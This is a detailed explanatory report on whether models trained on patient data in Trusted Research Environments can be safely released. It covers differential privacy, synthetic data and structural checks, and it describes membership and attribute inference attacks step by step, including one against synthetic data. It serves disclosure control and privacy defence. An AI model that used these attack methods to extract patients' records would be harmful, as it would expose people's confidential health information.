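An attacker who starts with a 1% probability has odds of 1 to 99. An epsilon of 1 allows those odds to rise to 2.7 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%. An epsilon of 8 allows them to rise to 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

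| Epsilon | Highest belief, starting from 1% | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 17% | 95% |
| 5 | 60% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.97% |

These figures are upper limits, and real attacks usually achieve much less. DP-SGD has a delta above zero, so its limits are slightly looser than the table's. In the studies covered by *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, private training made membership inference less successful even at moderate epsilon, although some attacks still worked when the noise was weak.

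The definition of differential privacy limits a model's leakage at any epsilon, though at 8 the limit rules out almost nothing. DARE UK overstates the problem when it says that no theoretical limit is available above an epsilon of 1, but it is right to advise TRE staff to attack a privately trained model before releasing it, as they would any other. If they release it at an epsilon of 8, they are relying much more on the results of those attacks than on the guarantee.

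A patient's protection also depends on what counts as one record. If the training software treats each X-ray as a record, the limit applies to each X-ray and not to each patient. For a patient with five X-rays in the data, an epsilon of 1 per X-ray becomes an epsilon of 5, and the attacker's belief could rise from 1% to 60% rather than to 2.7%.

### How much accuracy does privacy cost?

Mohammadi and colleagues collected results from medical studies that compared private and ordinary training. Some studies report accuracy and others report the AUC, which here measures how well a model tells patients with a condition from those without it (50% is still no better than guessing). The table shows a selection of these results, with each epsilon in brackets.

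| Data | Measure | Ordinary training | Stricter privacy | Looser privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 89.7% | 84.0% (0.5) | 87.4% (7.9) |
| Abdominal CT scans | AUC | 99.7% | 92.0% (0.5) | 99.3% (8) |
| Recordings of disordered speech | Accuracy | 99.1% | 88.3% (0.9) | 95.3% (7.5) |
| Photographs of skin | Accuracy | 69.1% | 43% (3) | 61.2% (10) |
| Tabular data | AUC | 98% | 70% (1) | 92% (10) |

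The review describes an epsilon of about 5 to 10 as strong privacy and finds that models usually perform almost as well as usual in that range. But "strong" overstates the protection, since a limit in that range would let an attacker's confidence rise from 1% to 97%. At an epsilon of about 1, where the guarantee is much stronger, several of the models lost so much accuracy that a clinic would have little reason to use them.

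Much of this loss may be avoidable. Developers often begin with a model that somebody has already trained on other images, a practice called pretraining, and then adapt it to their own. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, tested how much the starting model matters. Using 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets, they trained models to detect five findings from five different starting points. These are the average AUCs:

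| Starting point | Ordinary training | Epsilon of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| Everyday images, with labels | 84.6% | 66.8% |
| Everyday images, without labels | 85.7% | 73.2% |
| Other chest X-rays, pretrained privately | 84.4% | 77.2% |
| Other chest X-rays, pretrained ordinarily | 87.1% | 82.1% |

A model that started with random weights had to learn everything through the noise added for privacy, and it did barely better than guessing. A model that could already read chest X-rays lost only about 5 points. Loosening its privacy guarantee from an epsilon of 1 to 9 recovered only about 1 of those points, so a developer with a good starting model has little reason to settle for a loose guarantee. Training only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation) roughly halved the remaining drop in performance on the two datasets where the researchers tried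 it.

But the best starting model was trained on patients' X-rays, and private training in the second stage protects only the records used in that stage. The researchers therefore also pretrained a model privately, at an epsilon of 7.9, which lowered the final AUC by about another 5 points. This model still outperformed all three starting points that used no patient data when the second stage's epsilon was at most 1.

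Models trained on small datasets did worse. On the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training X-rays, the AUC of the model pretrained on labelled everyday images fell from 88.5% to 59.4%. Many TRE projects have far fewer patients than that.

### Losses for small groups

Differential privacy limits what a model can learn from any one record, so it also limits what the model can learn from a few similar records. The model can still learn a pattern found in thousands of patients despite the added noise, but it may miss one found in only five.

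Clipping can make this worse. *SoftAdaClip* (Soleymani, Dadsetan and Rudzicz, 2025) explains that patients from under-represented groups often have larger gradients, because the model finds them harder to predict. Suppose the maximum length is 10. A typical patient's gradient of 8 passes unchanged, while gradients of 20 and 1,000 from two unusual patients both shrink to 10. The model then learns much less from the unusual patients than it would in ordinary training. SoftAdaClip shrinks gradients along a smooth curve instead of cutting them off at a fixed length. At an epsilon of 8, this reduced performance gaps between groups by up to 87% compared with standard DP-SGD.

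Measurements of the harm to small groups are mixed. In Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' experiments, the worst-served group was usually patients aged 70 or over. With the best starting model and an epsilon of at most 1, the AUC fell by about 6 points for the worst-served group and about 5 for patients overall. With a starting model trained on labelled everyday images, both fell by about 18 points. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* cites a study from several hospitals in which the loss depended on how difficult the diagnosis was, not on the size of the group, though rare conditions were among the hardest to diagnose and lost the most.

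Private training can also make a model worse at predicting rare outcomes while barely changing its overall AUC. The comparative benchmark on mortality prediction found almost no change in AUC, but a drop in two measures that depend more on identifying the few patients who die. A small performance gap between groups also doesn't show that a model works well for any of them. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues' model trained from random initial weights had the smallest gap between age groups because it was nearly useless for all of them.

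### Weaker measures

DARE UK describes several cheaper protections for projects that cannot afford the loss of accuracy.

Researchers can train on aggregated data, for example by replacing exact ages with ten-year bands and merging rare diagnoses until each patient has the same record as several others. A model that stores these records reveals less about any one patient. DARE UK doubts that aggregation will be practical in many projects, since it often removes the details that predict the outcome.

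Researchers can also limit overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training records instead of general patterns. In a decision tree, they can require each end point to cover a minimum number of patients. Smith and colleagues point out that common software sets a risky default minimum of one. In a neural network, researchers can penalise large weights or randomly switch off parts of the network during training. DARE UK cites research on models trained across several sites in which such techniques balanced accuracy and privacy better than differential privacy did.

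Techniques that prevent overfitting usually improve a model anyway, so researchers have little reason not to use them. But they don't limit what the model reveals about the most unusual patient. One of the language models trained on Yale's clinical notes memorised a good deal of text while its diagnoses were still improving, so preventing overfitting would not have prevented the memorisation.

Some instance-based models have safer versions. A k-nearest neighbours model can count the patients within a fixed distance of a new patient instead of finding the closest few, and a support vector machine can apply random transformations that hide the original records. DARE UK reports that both versions can be provably differentially private but are less accurate. A standard support vector machine should still stay in the TRE, whatever its settings.

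### Two ways to use synthetic data

Researchers can also train on synthetic data without changing the training method. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) follows a report for the Royal Society in defining synthetic data as data that a purpose-built mathematical model or algorithm has generated to solve a data science task. The task matters because records that are realistic enough for one purpose may be useless for another.

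The simplest generators measure how often each value occurs in each column of the real data, then draw every column separately. The results have the right proportions of men and of pregnant patients, but some records may describe pregnant men. More complex generators also learn how the columns relate to one another, which makes their records more useful but increases the risk of reproducing an unusual patient's record.

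A TRE can use a generator in two ways. In the first, the generator and its synthetic records stay inside the TRE, and researchers train a predictive model on those records and ask to release only that model. DARE UK recommends that staff test the model exactly as if it had been trained on real patients' records, because details of those patients can pass through the synthetic records into the model. This route may suit instance-based models, since the records stored in the model file would be artificial, but staff would have to check that they were not near-copies of real ones.

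In the second, the TRE releases the synthetic records or the generator itself. This is riskier. A model that predicts death in hospital needs only the probability of death for a given set of characteristics, not how common each set is or whether anybody has it. A generator has to represent how all the characteristics and outcomes occur together, so it can contain more information about the patients than a predictive model. It can also produce as many records as its holder wants, which gives an attacker far more to study than a single synthetic dataset.

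DARE UK therefore says that synthetic data should still be considered personal data. An overfitted generator can simply return the records it learned from, and nothing about the word "synthetic" prevents this. DARE UK recommends that a TRE release a generator only if its training was provably differentially private, with the level of privacy fixed before the analysis begins. (Whether the law agrees that synthetic data is personal data is a separate matter.)

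### Attacks on synthetic data

*Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) judged that the synthetic files released by then posed relatively small risks, and expected the risks to stay small because artificial records cannot be matched to real people. But Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data*, examined a wide range of generators and found that the records either failed to prevent inference attacks or lost their usefulness.

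Synthetic data can help an attacker even if it contains no real records. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) describes an attack called singling out, in which the attacker uses the synthetic data to guess that a certain combination of values belongs to exactly one person in the original data. For example, if the synthetic data contains only one 34-year-old widower with gout, the original may well contain exactly one too.

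Many organisations judge the privacy of synthetic data by how closely it resembles the original. The most popular measure, distance to closest record, is the distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one. In the usual test, the synthetic data passes if it is no closer to the training records than a separate set of real records is. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) notes that people who use such measures rarely explain why the measures should indicate privacy.

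Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, checked whether they do. They combined three generators with three public datasets, two from censuses and one from a bank, and produced more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. In seven of the nine combinations, every dataset passed the similarity tests. The researchers then tried membership inference on the 100 records in each combination that looked most vulnerable:

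1. The attacker trains 1,000 generators on similar data, half of them with the target's record and half without it.
2. Each generator produces a synthetic dataset.
3. The attacker counts how many synthetic records match the target on various random subsets of columns, such as age and occupation, or occupation and marital status.
4. A second model learns which patterns of counts suggest that the target's record was in the data.

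In most combinations, the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of the targets, and for some it exceeded 0.8. It worked equally well on datasets that passed the similarity tests and those that failed. It also worked on some people who weren't unusual. When the researchers attacked every record in one of the census datasets, 20% of them had an AUC of at least 0.6. Against newer diffusion models, a different attack identified more than 10% of members with no false alarms, although each test involved only 200 non-members.

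The similarity tests fail because a person's record can influence synthetic data without any synthetic record closely resembling it. Including a widower with gout in the original data might slightly increase the numbers of synthetic widowers and synthetic gout patients, and an attacker can detect his influence from many such counts.

Checking for exact copies of real records is also a poor test of privacy. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that a match may be innocent, because two people can share the same values, and that finding no matches does not establish privacy. It adds that a failed attack rules out only that attack, made with the same background knowledge. A TRE therefore can't conclude from such tests alone that a generator without a privacy guarantee is safe to release.

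### Generators with a guarantee

A differentially private generator limits each person's influence on everything it produces. AIM, a well-known generator for tabular data, starts with a rough model of the data and looks for small tables of counts, such as age by diagnosis, that the model gets badly wrong. It measures those tables with added noise, adjusts the model to fit them, and repeats. Because the noise is added before AIM generates any records, the privacy guarantee covers the records and any model later trained on them.

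*Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) argues for publishing behavioural health data in this way. The paper also reports a simulated attack on its own synthetic data. The attacker knew the target's characteristics, held half of the real data and could repeatedly request new synthetic datasets, checking how close the nearest record in each came to the target. Such a test is useful even when there is a privacy guarantee, because it can expose a mistake in the software.

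The guarantee reduces accuracy here too, possibly by more than in private training, because a generator has to learn every relationship in the data through the noise rather than the single one a predictive model needs. In one study covered by Mohammadi and colleagues, a generator of health records had an AUC of 80.0% without privacy, 66.1% at an epsilon of 1 and only 67.8% at an epsilon of 10. Researchers who know which model they want to release should probably train it privately before they consider a private generator.

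### Where synthetic data is useful

Synthetic data works best when nobody will rely on the results. *Confidentiality and linked data* gives the example of researchers who use it to develop and correct code on their own computers, then run the code on the real records inside the TRE. The synthetic file needs the right column names, formats and plausible values, but it doesn't matter if the relationship between smoking and cancer is wrong. The same is true for a class learning to clean hospital data, or engineers checking that a pipeline can handle missing dates. A crude generator with a very strict epsilon should be enough for all of these, and a file made up from the list of variables, without using any patient's record, might be enough too.

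Synthetic data must be closer to the original data when it is used to produce research findings. *Anonymising Clinical Data for Secondary Use* (2023) notes that the closeness required depends on the use, and that synthetic records could replace real ones if they gave equivalent results for the analysis in question. But researchers can confirm that the results are equivalent only by repeating the analysis on the real records. They might reasonably use synthetic data to explore an idea, as long as somebody checks the result inside the TRE before anyone acts on it.

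Synthetic data is poorly suited to training models for clinical prediction. A model trained on synthetic patients inherits the generator's mistakes, and DARE UK expects it to perform worse on real ones. Rare cases are even harder to handle. If only six patients in the data have a certain reaction to a drug, a generator that describes them closely risks exposing them, while one that describes them loosely loses what distinguishes them from other patients. A strict differential privacy guarantee forces the generator to lose that detail. Researchers who study such patients therefore need the real records, and a model that learns enough from six people to be useful may not be safe to release.

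## How do you tell a releasable model from one that must stay?

A TRE can reasonably release a model if its file contains no patient records, none of its predictions depends on just a few people, and the best available attacks stay within a limit the data's owner agreed to in advance. A file that contains records has to stay. If a model fails another check, researchers can usually retrain it and submit it again. It makes sense to run the quick checks first, because finding out a model's type takes a minute, while a thorough attack can mean training a hundred extra models.

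### Does the file contain records?

An instance-based model, such as k-nearest neighbours, a kernel support vector machine or a Gaussian process, must stay in the secure environment, and the checker needs no further tests to decide this. These models store training records to compare with new cases, and anyone who opens the file can read those records without having to attack the model.

*Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), a poster, gives two options. Researchers can anonymise the training data and remove stored records where possible, or the TRE can keep the model behind a service that only trusted users may query. The poster also proposes sorting models into a small number of groups by the type of output they produce instead of by training algorithm. When somebody asks to release an unfamiliar model, staff and researchers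 would only have to agree on its group, which would determine the remaining checks.

A file can be unsafe to release even if it holds a safe type of model. Python's usual format for saving objects, for instance, can store a table of patients as well as model weights. A TRE should therefore accept only formats on an approved list and have someone read the training code. Staff should also run the model on records with known answers to confirm that it is the one the researchers described.

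### How many people are behind each prediction?

The next step is to check the model's structure. Preen and Smith, in *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models*, adapt three rules that output checkers already apply to tables and regressions.

A regression should have at least ten more records than coefficients. A line that predicts blood pressure from age has two coefficients, so if it is fitted to only two patients, it passes exactly through both, and anyone who knows their ages can read off their blood pressures. For a tree, the checker instead counts the numbers that define its branches, and for a neural network, the checker counts its weights.

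A cell in a table should describe at least a minimum number of people, such as ten. A decision tree sorts patients into end points just as a table sorts them into cells, so a checker with the training data can count the patients in each end point. For more complex models, the checker can count how many other training patients get the same output as each patient. This count depends on how the outputs are rounded. For example, predicted risks of 71.32% and 71.34% match at one decimal place but not at two.

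Results should also avoid what checkers call class disclosure, which means revealing something about everyone in a group. If a table shows no survivors among patients over 90 with sepsis, anyone who knows that a neighbour was one of them learns that the neighbour died. Preen and Smith check models for this by looking for any predicted probability below the minimum group size divided by the number of training records. With a minimum of ten and 5,000 records, the limit is 0.2%, so a model that gave some patient a 0.1% chance of survival would fail. Private training helps little here because epsilon is multiplied by the size of the group, so an epsilon of 0.5 for one person becomes 10 for a group of 20.

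These rules suit regressions and trees better than large neural networks. Nearly all large networks have far more weights than training records, so a TRE that refused models for this reason would refuse nearly all of them, including some that are probably harmless. The health-record model that Stibbe and colleagues audited had 49.5 million weights and was trained on records from 228,508 patients, yet it leaked very little. For a neural network, failing this rule is only a reason to test more carefully.

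### Checks before training

Researchers can avoid many failures by choosing safer settings at the start, and SACRO-ML helps them do this with modified versions of standard tools, called safe wrappers. A researcher who wants a random forest loads the package's version instead of the standard one and types the same commands. The wrapper compares the researcher's settings with limits the TRE has chosen and warns about any that are likely to make the model disclosive. The default settings are often among them. Smith and colleagues reason that researchers are legally responsible for their settings but can't be expected to remember which ones are dangerous. When new research shows that a setting is riskier than people thought, TRE staff only have to change one file.

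Choosing the limits is difficult because the same settings can be safe on one dataset and very risky on another. Preen and Smith therefore asked the easier question of whether the riskiest settings on one dataset also tend to be the riskiest on others. They used many combinations of settings to train decision trees, random forests and XGBoost models (which build trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it) on six medical datasets. They attacked every model with the likelihood-ratio attack, using 100 extra models each time, and ranked the settings by how well the attack worked.

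The rankings were fairly similar across datasets. On a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship, the average agreement was 0.64 for decision trees, 0.72 for random forests and 0.67 for XGBoost.

The researchers then used the results from one dataset, of 1,776 intensive care patients, to write a few simple rules for predicting which settings would fall in the riskiest fifth. One rule flags settings that allow a decision tree to have more than seven questions in a row, end points with seven or fewer patients, and splits of groups of 15 or fewer. The rules performed as follows on the other five datasets.

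| Model | Average accuracy | Share of the riskiest settings caught | Share of flagged settings that were among the riskiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 91.4% | 86–98% | 68–77% |
| Random forest | 95.2% | 87–95% | 80–87% |
| XGBoost | 94.1% | 78–94% | 76–92% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because a rule that never flagged anything would be right 80% of the time. But the rules catch most of the riskiest settings before anyone has trained a model, and avoiding those settings barely reduced the models' performance. On a dataset of hospital deaths, the best decision tree's AUC fell by 0.0011. On another dataset, the best random forest's AUC fell by 0.005, while the attack's AUC fell by 0.13. Preen and Smith conclude that researchers who want to use the riskiest settings should first have to show that they need them, which seems fair when safer settings perform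 almost as well.

### Cheap checks after training

A setting such as "at least five patients per end point" is only a lower limit, so the finished tree may be safer than its settings suggest. Preen and Smith applied their structural rules to about 73,600 combinations of model, settings and dataset, and compared the results with those of the attack.

Almost every model that failed the combined structural check had an attack score above zero, but so did many that passed. A TRE can therefore send back a model that fails without running an attack, but it can't release one just because it passes. Preen and Smith stress this difference between ruling out a release and declaring a model safe, and it applies to every test in this section except a strong privacy guarantee.

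But a score above zero is weak evidence of a leak, since random guessing can produce one. Suppose half of the records are members and an attack flags six as members, five of them correctly. Its accuracy on those six is 83%, but guessing would do at least as well about 11% of the time. The researchers tested all their results this way. The attack beat chance for only 451 of the combinations at a very low false positive rate, and for 97 at an even lower rate. Among those results, models that failed the structural check no longer looked worse than the others.

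The difference did appear on another measure. The researchers ranked records by the attack's estimate of how likely each was to be a member, then subtracted the share of members at the bottom from the share at the top. If members make up 80% of the top 1% of records and 30% of the bottom 1%, the score is 0.5. Scores were rarely due to chance, and they were higher for models that failed the structural check. So the structural check probably does identify the leakier models, but there is little evidence that it identifies the ones from which an attacker could name a few patients with near certainty.

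### Attacking the model with held-back records

Models that pass the quick checks go on to simulated attacks. To test whether an attack can distinguish members from non-members, staff need records of both kinds, drawn from the same population. They have to set the non-members aside before the project begins and never show them to the researchers, who might otherwise use them to adjust the model and make the comparison unfair.

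A small project may struggle to spare records for testing. If a study of a rare disease has 250 patients and the TRE holds back 50, one false alarm gives a false positive rate of 2%, so staff cannot measure how the attack performs at 0.1%. The projects whose patients are easiest to identify are therefore the hardest to test. If the attack finds nothing on such a model, staff should give that result less weight than they would for a model trained on 50,000 patients.

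SACRO-ML can run the likelihood-ratio attack and the worst-case attack, which learns from the model's outputs on its real training records. It can also run an attribute attack, which hides one value in a patient's record and tries every possibility, as the attacker did with the MP's weight and blood pressure. If one value, or one unbroken range of values, gives the highest confidence and that confidence exceeds a set threshold, the software guesses it. Otherwise, it records "don't know". A guess about a number counts as correct only if the whole range is within 10% of the true value, so for an 80 kg patient it must lie between 72 and 88 kg.

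The software reports results separately for each attribute, so staff and researchers can discuss each one. A small leak of HIV status may be unacceptable even if a much larger leak of height would be acceptable. The attacks can also run on a file of saved predictions, so staff can test models written in languages that the package doesn't support.

HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models* describes how the University of Dundee's TRE does this. Researchers may have to fill in a triage form at the start of the project, which staff review again before release. A technical expert then uses several methods to attack the model, with full access to its weights, and staff base their decision on the worst results. HIC also treats the transfer of a model between two projects inside the TRE as a release followed by an import. This is sensible because the second team may not have permission to see the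 first team's data.

### Whose data is it, and who might attack?

The same attack result can be harmless in one project and serious in another. If the training data covers every adult in a region, membership inference reveals nothing new because everyone already knows who is in the data, although attribute inference still might. If the data comes from an addiction clinic, membership inference can reveal that someone was a patient there.

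The TRE also has to consider what an attacker might already know. Suppose an attack finds 1% of members and wrongly flags 0.1% of non-members. In a town of 10,000 people, 100 of whom are in the data, a flagged person has about a 9% chance of being one of them. If the attacker starts with a list of 1,000 people who visited the clinic, 100 of whom are in the data, that chance rises to about 53%. A receptionist or an insurer might have such a list. Staff should therefore ask who could plausibly narrow the search, and work out the risk from that person as well as from a stranger.

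The intended recipient matters too, but less than applicants tend to hope. A hospital that has signed a contract is much less likely to attack a model than an anonymous stranger, and the TRE would know whom to sue if it did. But the hospital's copy could be stolen, or a new owner might misuse it. A reliable recipient can justify releasing a borderline model, but not one that contains patient records.

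### The RELEASE-AI framework

Different people carry out these checks at different times, so somebody has to make sure that each one happens. Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, divide the work into six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Their framework, RELEASE-AI, assigns each of its 28 practical statements to a role, such as researcher or TRE operator, and gives it a priority of "must", "should" or "could", so that a small TRE can start with the essentials. The measures include good code and documentation, private training, query services, licences, test attacks on the model before release and training for people in each role.

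Starting at the design phase is probably the framework's most useful feature. If researchers choose a kernel support vector machine early in a project, output checkers can only tell them at the end that they chose wrongly. And nobody can hold back records for testing once the researchers have seen them all.

RELEASE-AI also sorts projects into tiers for disclosure control, according to how likely an attack is and how severe the leak of sensitive data could be. A TRE that adopted this idea might set requirements along these lines:

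| | Leak would do little harm | Leak would do serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack unlikely | Check the model's type and structure | Add simulated attacks with held-back records |
| Attack likely | Add simulated attacks with held-back records | Require strict private training as well, or keep the model in |

A model trained on data from a large, varied population to predict missed appointments might belong in the top left. One trained on a sexual health clinic's records and intended for publication on a website would belong in the bottom right.

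Tiers save staff from spending weeks running test attacks on a model whose leaks would harm no one. Their weakness is that they depend on judging how likely an attack is, which is hard because a TRE would probably never hear of most attacks. The severity of a leak is much easier to judge, since the data's owner knows what the records contain. When likelihood and severity suggest different tiers, a TRE would do better to rely on severity.

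### Can a test protect against later attacks?

The most serious objection to deciding releases by testing is that a model that resists every attack known in 2026 may be vulnerable to one published in 2030, and the TRE can't recall a model it has released.

Smith and colleagues use a worst-case attack to decide whether a model can be released. Because the attack starts with the real membership list, they treat its success as an upper limit on what a later attacker could manage. That seems a little too strong, and the result is better understood as a demanding estimate. The attack uses only the model's answers and interprets them with one kind of classifier, a random forest by default. Someone who holds the model file could also study the weights, perhaps with a method that nobody has thought of yet.

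*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that each release come with a certificate recording the model's version and tier, the tests and their results, and how long the certificate is valid. This would work well for a model on the TRE's own server, because staff could repeat the tests when the certificate expired and close the service if the model failed. If a copy had already left the TRE, an expired certificate would at best persuade honest users to stop using it.

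Structural checks and private training hold up better over time. If every end point in a tree describes at least ten patients, no future attack can find an end point that describes only one, although it might still combine several trees to single out a patient. A differential privacy guarantee covers future attacks by definition, but it is only meaningful if epsilon is small enough. How much of this protection a TRE should require depends partly on how long the data will stay sensitive. Someone's exam results may hardly matter after 20 years, but their genome will still be sensitive because it also reveals information about their children.

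### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Every threshold in these checks is a judgement. No mathematical rule makes ten extra records safe and nine unsafe, and Preen and Smith call their own cut-off at the riskiest fifth somewhat arbitrary. The data's owner normally has to approve the level of risk, but may not know what an attack AUC of 0.6 means for patients. A group whose work appears in DARE UK's *AI Risk Report* set out to learn how much risk data providers would accept and how to help them quantify it. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, developed their own risk assessment after workshops with researchers, data owners and the public.

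Checkers can reply that the minimum cell size in a table is also a convention, and that TREs have relied on it for decades. An arbitrary limit is still useful if staff set it before they see the model, because it stops them from relaxing the standard for a persuasive applicant. But checkers have long experience of which tables cause trouble, and nobody has comparable experience with models. It would help to express limits in terms a patient could understand, such as "nobody with a list of our clinic's visitors should be able to become more than 20% sure that someone was in the study". Staff could then work out which attack results would meet that limit.

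#### Apparent disclosure

People also disagree about whether a result that only appears to reveal something about a person should count as a disclosure. Suppose a TRE adds random noise to a table, and one cell comes out as 1. The table can be safe by the standard of differential privacy, because the real count may have been 0 or 3. But the cell seems to describe one person, and a checker who applies the usual minimum count would refuse it.

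The same problem comes up with models. A computer scientist who sees a forest with single-person end points asks whether an attack on it beats chance, and often the attack doesn't. A statistician objects to a prediction that came from one patient even without an attack. Smith and colleagues think machine learning researchers concentrated on average results partly because they misunderstood how TREs assess risk. Traditional checkers look at every cell in a table, so they focus on the worst-protected person.

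There are good reasons to count apparent disclosures. An employer who wrongly concludes that an applicant was in a study of drug users may reject them without ever saying why. Patients may also withdraw their consent after a newspaper reports that a model "exposed" someone, whether or not it did. But if apparent disclosures count, a TRE would have to refuse noisy tables and synthetic records that reveal nothing, because a made-up patient will sometimes resemble a real one.

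According to Preen and Smith, checkers at most TREs already consider whether the target of an attack could discredit it. If a journalist claims that a model shows an MP was in a cancer study, the MP can run the same attack on people who certainly weren't. If it flags many of them too, the claim is no longer credible. This defence is less useful to people without the money or expertise to mount it, and it fails against an attack that makes few mistakes.

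A TRE can mostly avoid this dispute for trees, because larger end points reduce accuracy so little that staff can insist on them whether or not anyone has shown that small ones leak. The dispute matters more for models that would lose a lot of accuracy if retrained. For those models, it seems reasonable to treat an apparent disclosure as a real one when a false belief about someone would hurt them about as much as a true one, as with HIV, addiction or mental illness, and otherwise to use the measured risk.

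### Four invented cases

#### A logistic regression with 20 coefficients

Researchers have trained a logistic regression with 20 coefficients on the records of 50,000 patients to predict death within a year. Making predictions doesn't require the records, but the software may have saved them with the model, so the checker asks for the coefficients in a plain text file.

If a coefficient stands for a disease that only three patients had, and all three died, the software will give it an enormous value, which reveals their deaths. The checker should ask how many patients each yes-or-no variable applies to, and how many of them died. The model may also fail the class disclosure rule. With a minimum group of ten, the rule allows no predicted risk below 0.02%, and the risk for a healthy 20-year-old could easily be lower. A checker can waive the rule here, because the low figure comes from a trend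 across all 50,000 patients.

This model can be released without first testing it with attacks. Even under UK LLC's blanket ban, someone would have to decide whether a logistic regression is an AI model or an ordinary statistic.

#### A support vector machine with 3,000 patient records

The model file contains 3,000 patients' records, which the model compares with new patients using a kernel. The file must stay in the secure environment regardless of attack results, contracts or who would receive it.

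The project may be easy to rescue. The researchers could try a model with a straight boundary, which doesn't need to store records. If accuracy hardly drops, they can submit that version, and the checker can treat it much like the regression. They could also train a small forest or a differentially private support vector machine. If only the original is accurate enough, the TRE can consider running it as a service.

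#### A forest with single-person end points

This forest has 100 trees, trained on 5,000 patients with no limit on depth and the usual default minimum of one patient per end point. Each tree has about 500 branching points, so the forest's branches are defined by at least 50,000 numbers, ten times the number of patients. The forest fails the checks on both parameter count and group size, so staff can send it back without running test attacks on it.

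Requiring at least ten patients per end point may not be enough. One of Preen and Smith's rules flags any forest with more than 35 trees if the trees can be four or more questions deep and each branch is limited to some of the variables, whatever the size of the end points. The researchers could instead train 20 trees, each at most five questions deep, with at least ten patients per end point. Each tree would have at most 31 branching points, so the forest would have at most 620, and none of the rules would flag it.

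The new forest should then go through simulated attacks on held-back records, because good structure doesn't prove it is safe. If the attacks' success stays within the agreed limit, the new forest can be released in place of the original, which must stay in the secure environment.

#### A language model fine-tuned on clinical notes

The researchers have fine-tuned a public eight-billion-weight language model on notes from 10,000 patients. The model file doesn't contain the notes themselves, and comparing the number of weights with the number of patients is not very informative, since most of what the weights encode came from other text. The decision therefore depends on the attacks, which are least reassuring for this kind of model. Staff can check every output of a model that predicts death, because it gives one number per patient, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the ways a language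 model might continue a prompt. Li and colleagues recovered more than 3,000 identifiers from a very similar model.

Removing names before training would help, but a distinctive story about a patient's divorce and overdose could still identify them. Strict differentially private training might produce a releasable version if it treated all of a patient's notes as one record. But *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* notes that differential privacy reduces memorisation without stopping a model from disclosing what its developers deliberately trained it to provide. This model would therefore still leak if the researchers trained it to recall a named patient's history.

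In its current form, the model must stay in the secure environment. If the researchers only want to predict a diagnosis, they may not need a language model. They could count how often certain medical terms appear in each patient's notes, train a regression on the counts, and apply to release the regression instead. The checker would want to read the list of terms first, in case it includes a patient's surname.

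## How much does query-only access protect?

If a model has to stay in the secure environment, the TRE can still let people outside use it by running it as a service. Users send inputs through a fixed interface and receive only the model's answers, so nobody outside holds the model file. But each answer can reveal a little about the people in the training data, and some attacks need only one or two answers. The protection depends mostly on what the service returns and how often people can query it.

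### The parts of a hosted service

In *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI*, Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues describe how a TRE can host a model. A hospital's software sends a patient's details to an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests between programs. A server inside the TRE runs a script that converts the details into the form the model expects, passes them to the model and sends back the prediction. Existing programs such as TensorFlow Serving and MLflow handle most of these steps. Hotchkiss and colleagues have developed this kind of hosting for Dementias Platform UK, a working TRE.

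Query-only access hides only the weights. To protect the training data as well, the host has to control who queries the model, what they ask and what they get back.

The first protection is to check identity by making users log in. The server can also reject requests from unfamiliar network addresses. DARE UK gives the example of a service that accepts requests only from NHS Scotland. An address shows only which organisation a request came from, so the host needs individual accounts too.

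The host can limit how many queries users send in a given period, and what kind. Many attacks use invented patients, or a real patient with a few details changed. If users could send only a patient number, and the server fetched the record from the hospital's own system, an attacker could not make up inputs. This would also rule out some honest uses, such as a doctor asking how quitting smoking would change a patient's risk.

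Coarser outputs also help. The attacker worked out the MP's weight and blood pressure by comparing exact confidence scores. If the service had answered only "likely" or "unlikely", with the cutoff at 50%, the best two combinations would have produced the same answer. However, a doctor choosing a treatment may need to know whether a risk is 55% or 90%.

The host should also log every query. DARE UK suggests looking for large numbers of repetitive queries from one address, which may indicate an attack. A log of patients' details is confidential, so it needs the same protection as the training data.

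Finally, DARE UK recommends that an outside party test the limits, as outside testers already do for TREs' other defences. The test should include attacks that use permitted queries, which a tester who only tries to break into the server would miss. Testing matters because query controls have been studied less than disclosure controls. GRAIMATTER did not have time to investigate them in detail, and DARE UK advises caution in applying its own recommendations on them.

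A hospital may be reluctant to send its patients' details to someone else's server. Hotchkiss and colleagues suggest homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate a prediction from data it cannot read. This protects the new patient but not the people in the training data, and it prevents the host from checking whether an input looks like a real patient. Data providers at their workshop still ranked homomorphic encryption first among the measures that would give them confidence in a model, with secure hosting third and differential privacy fifth. Some declined to rank the measures because they felt they knew too little.

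### Web services and installed software

The researchers could instead build the model into software that each hospital installs. The software can require a password, count queries and encrypt the model file. But it has to decrypt the model to make a prediction, so the hospital's computer must have access to the key. Anyone who controls that computer could copy the decrypted model from its memory, or reset the counter and keep querying the model.

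With a web service, the counter and the log are on a server that the attacker does not control. The host can see unusual activity and correct a mistake for every user at once. But installed software works without a connection, and new patients' details never leave the hospital. DARE UK suggests adding disclosure controls where users might get round the query limits. A support vector machine that stores patient records should not go into installed software, because breaking the encryption would expose the records.

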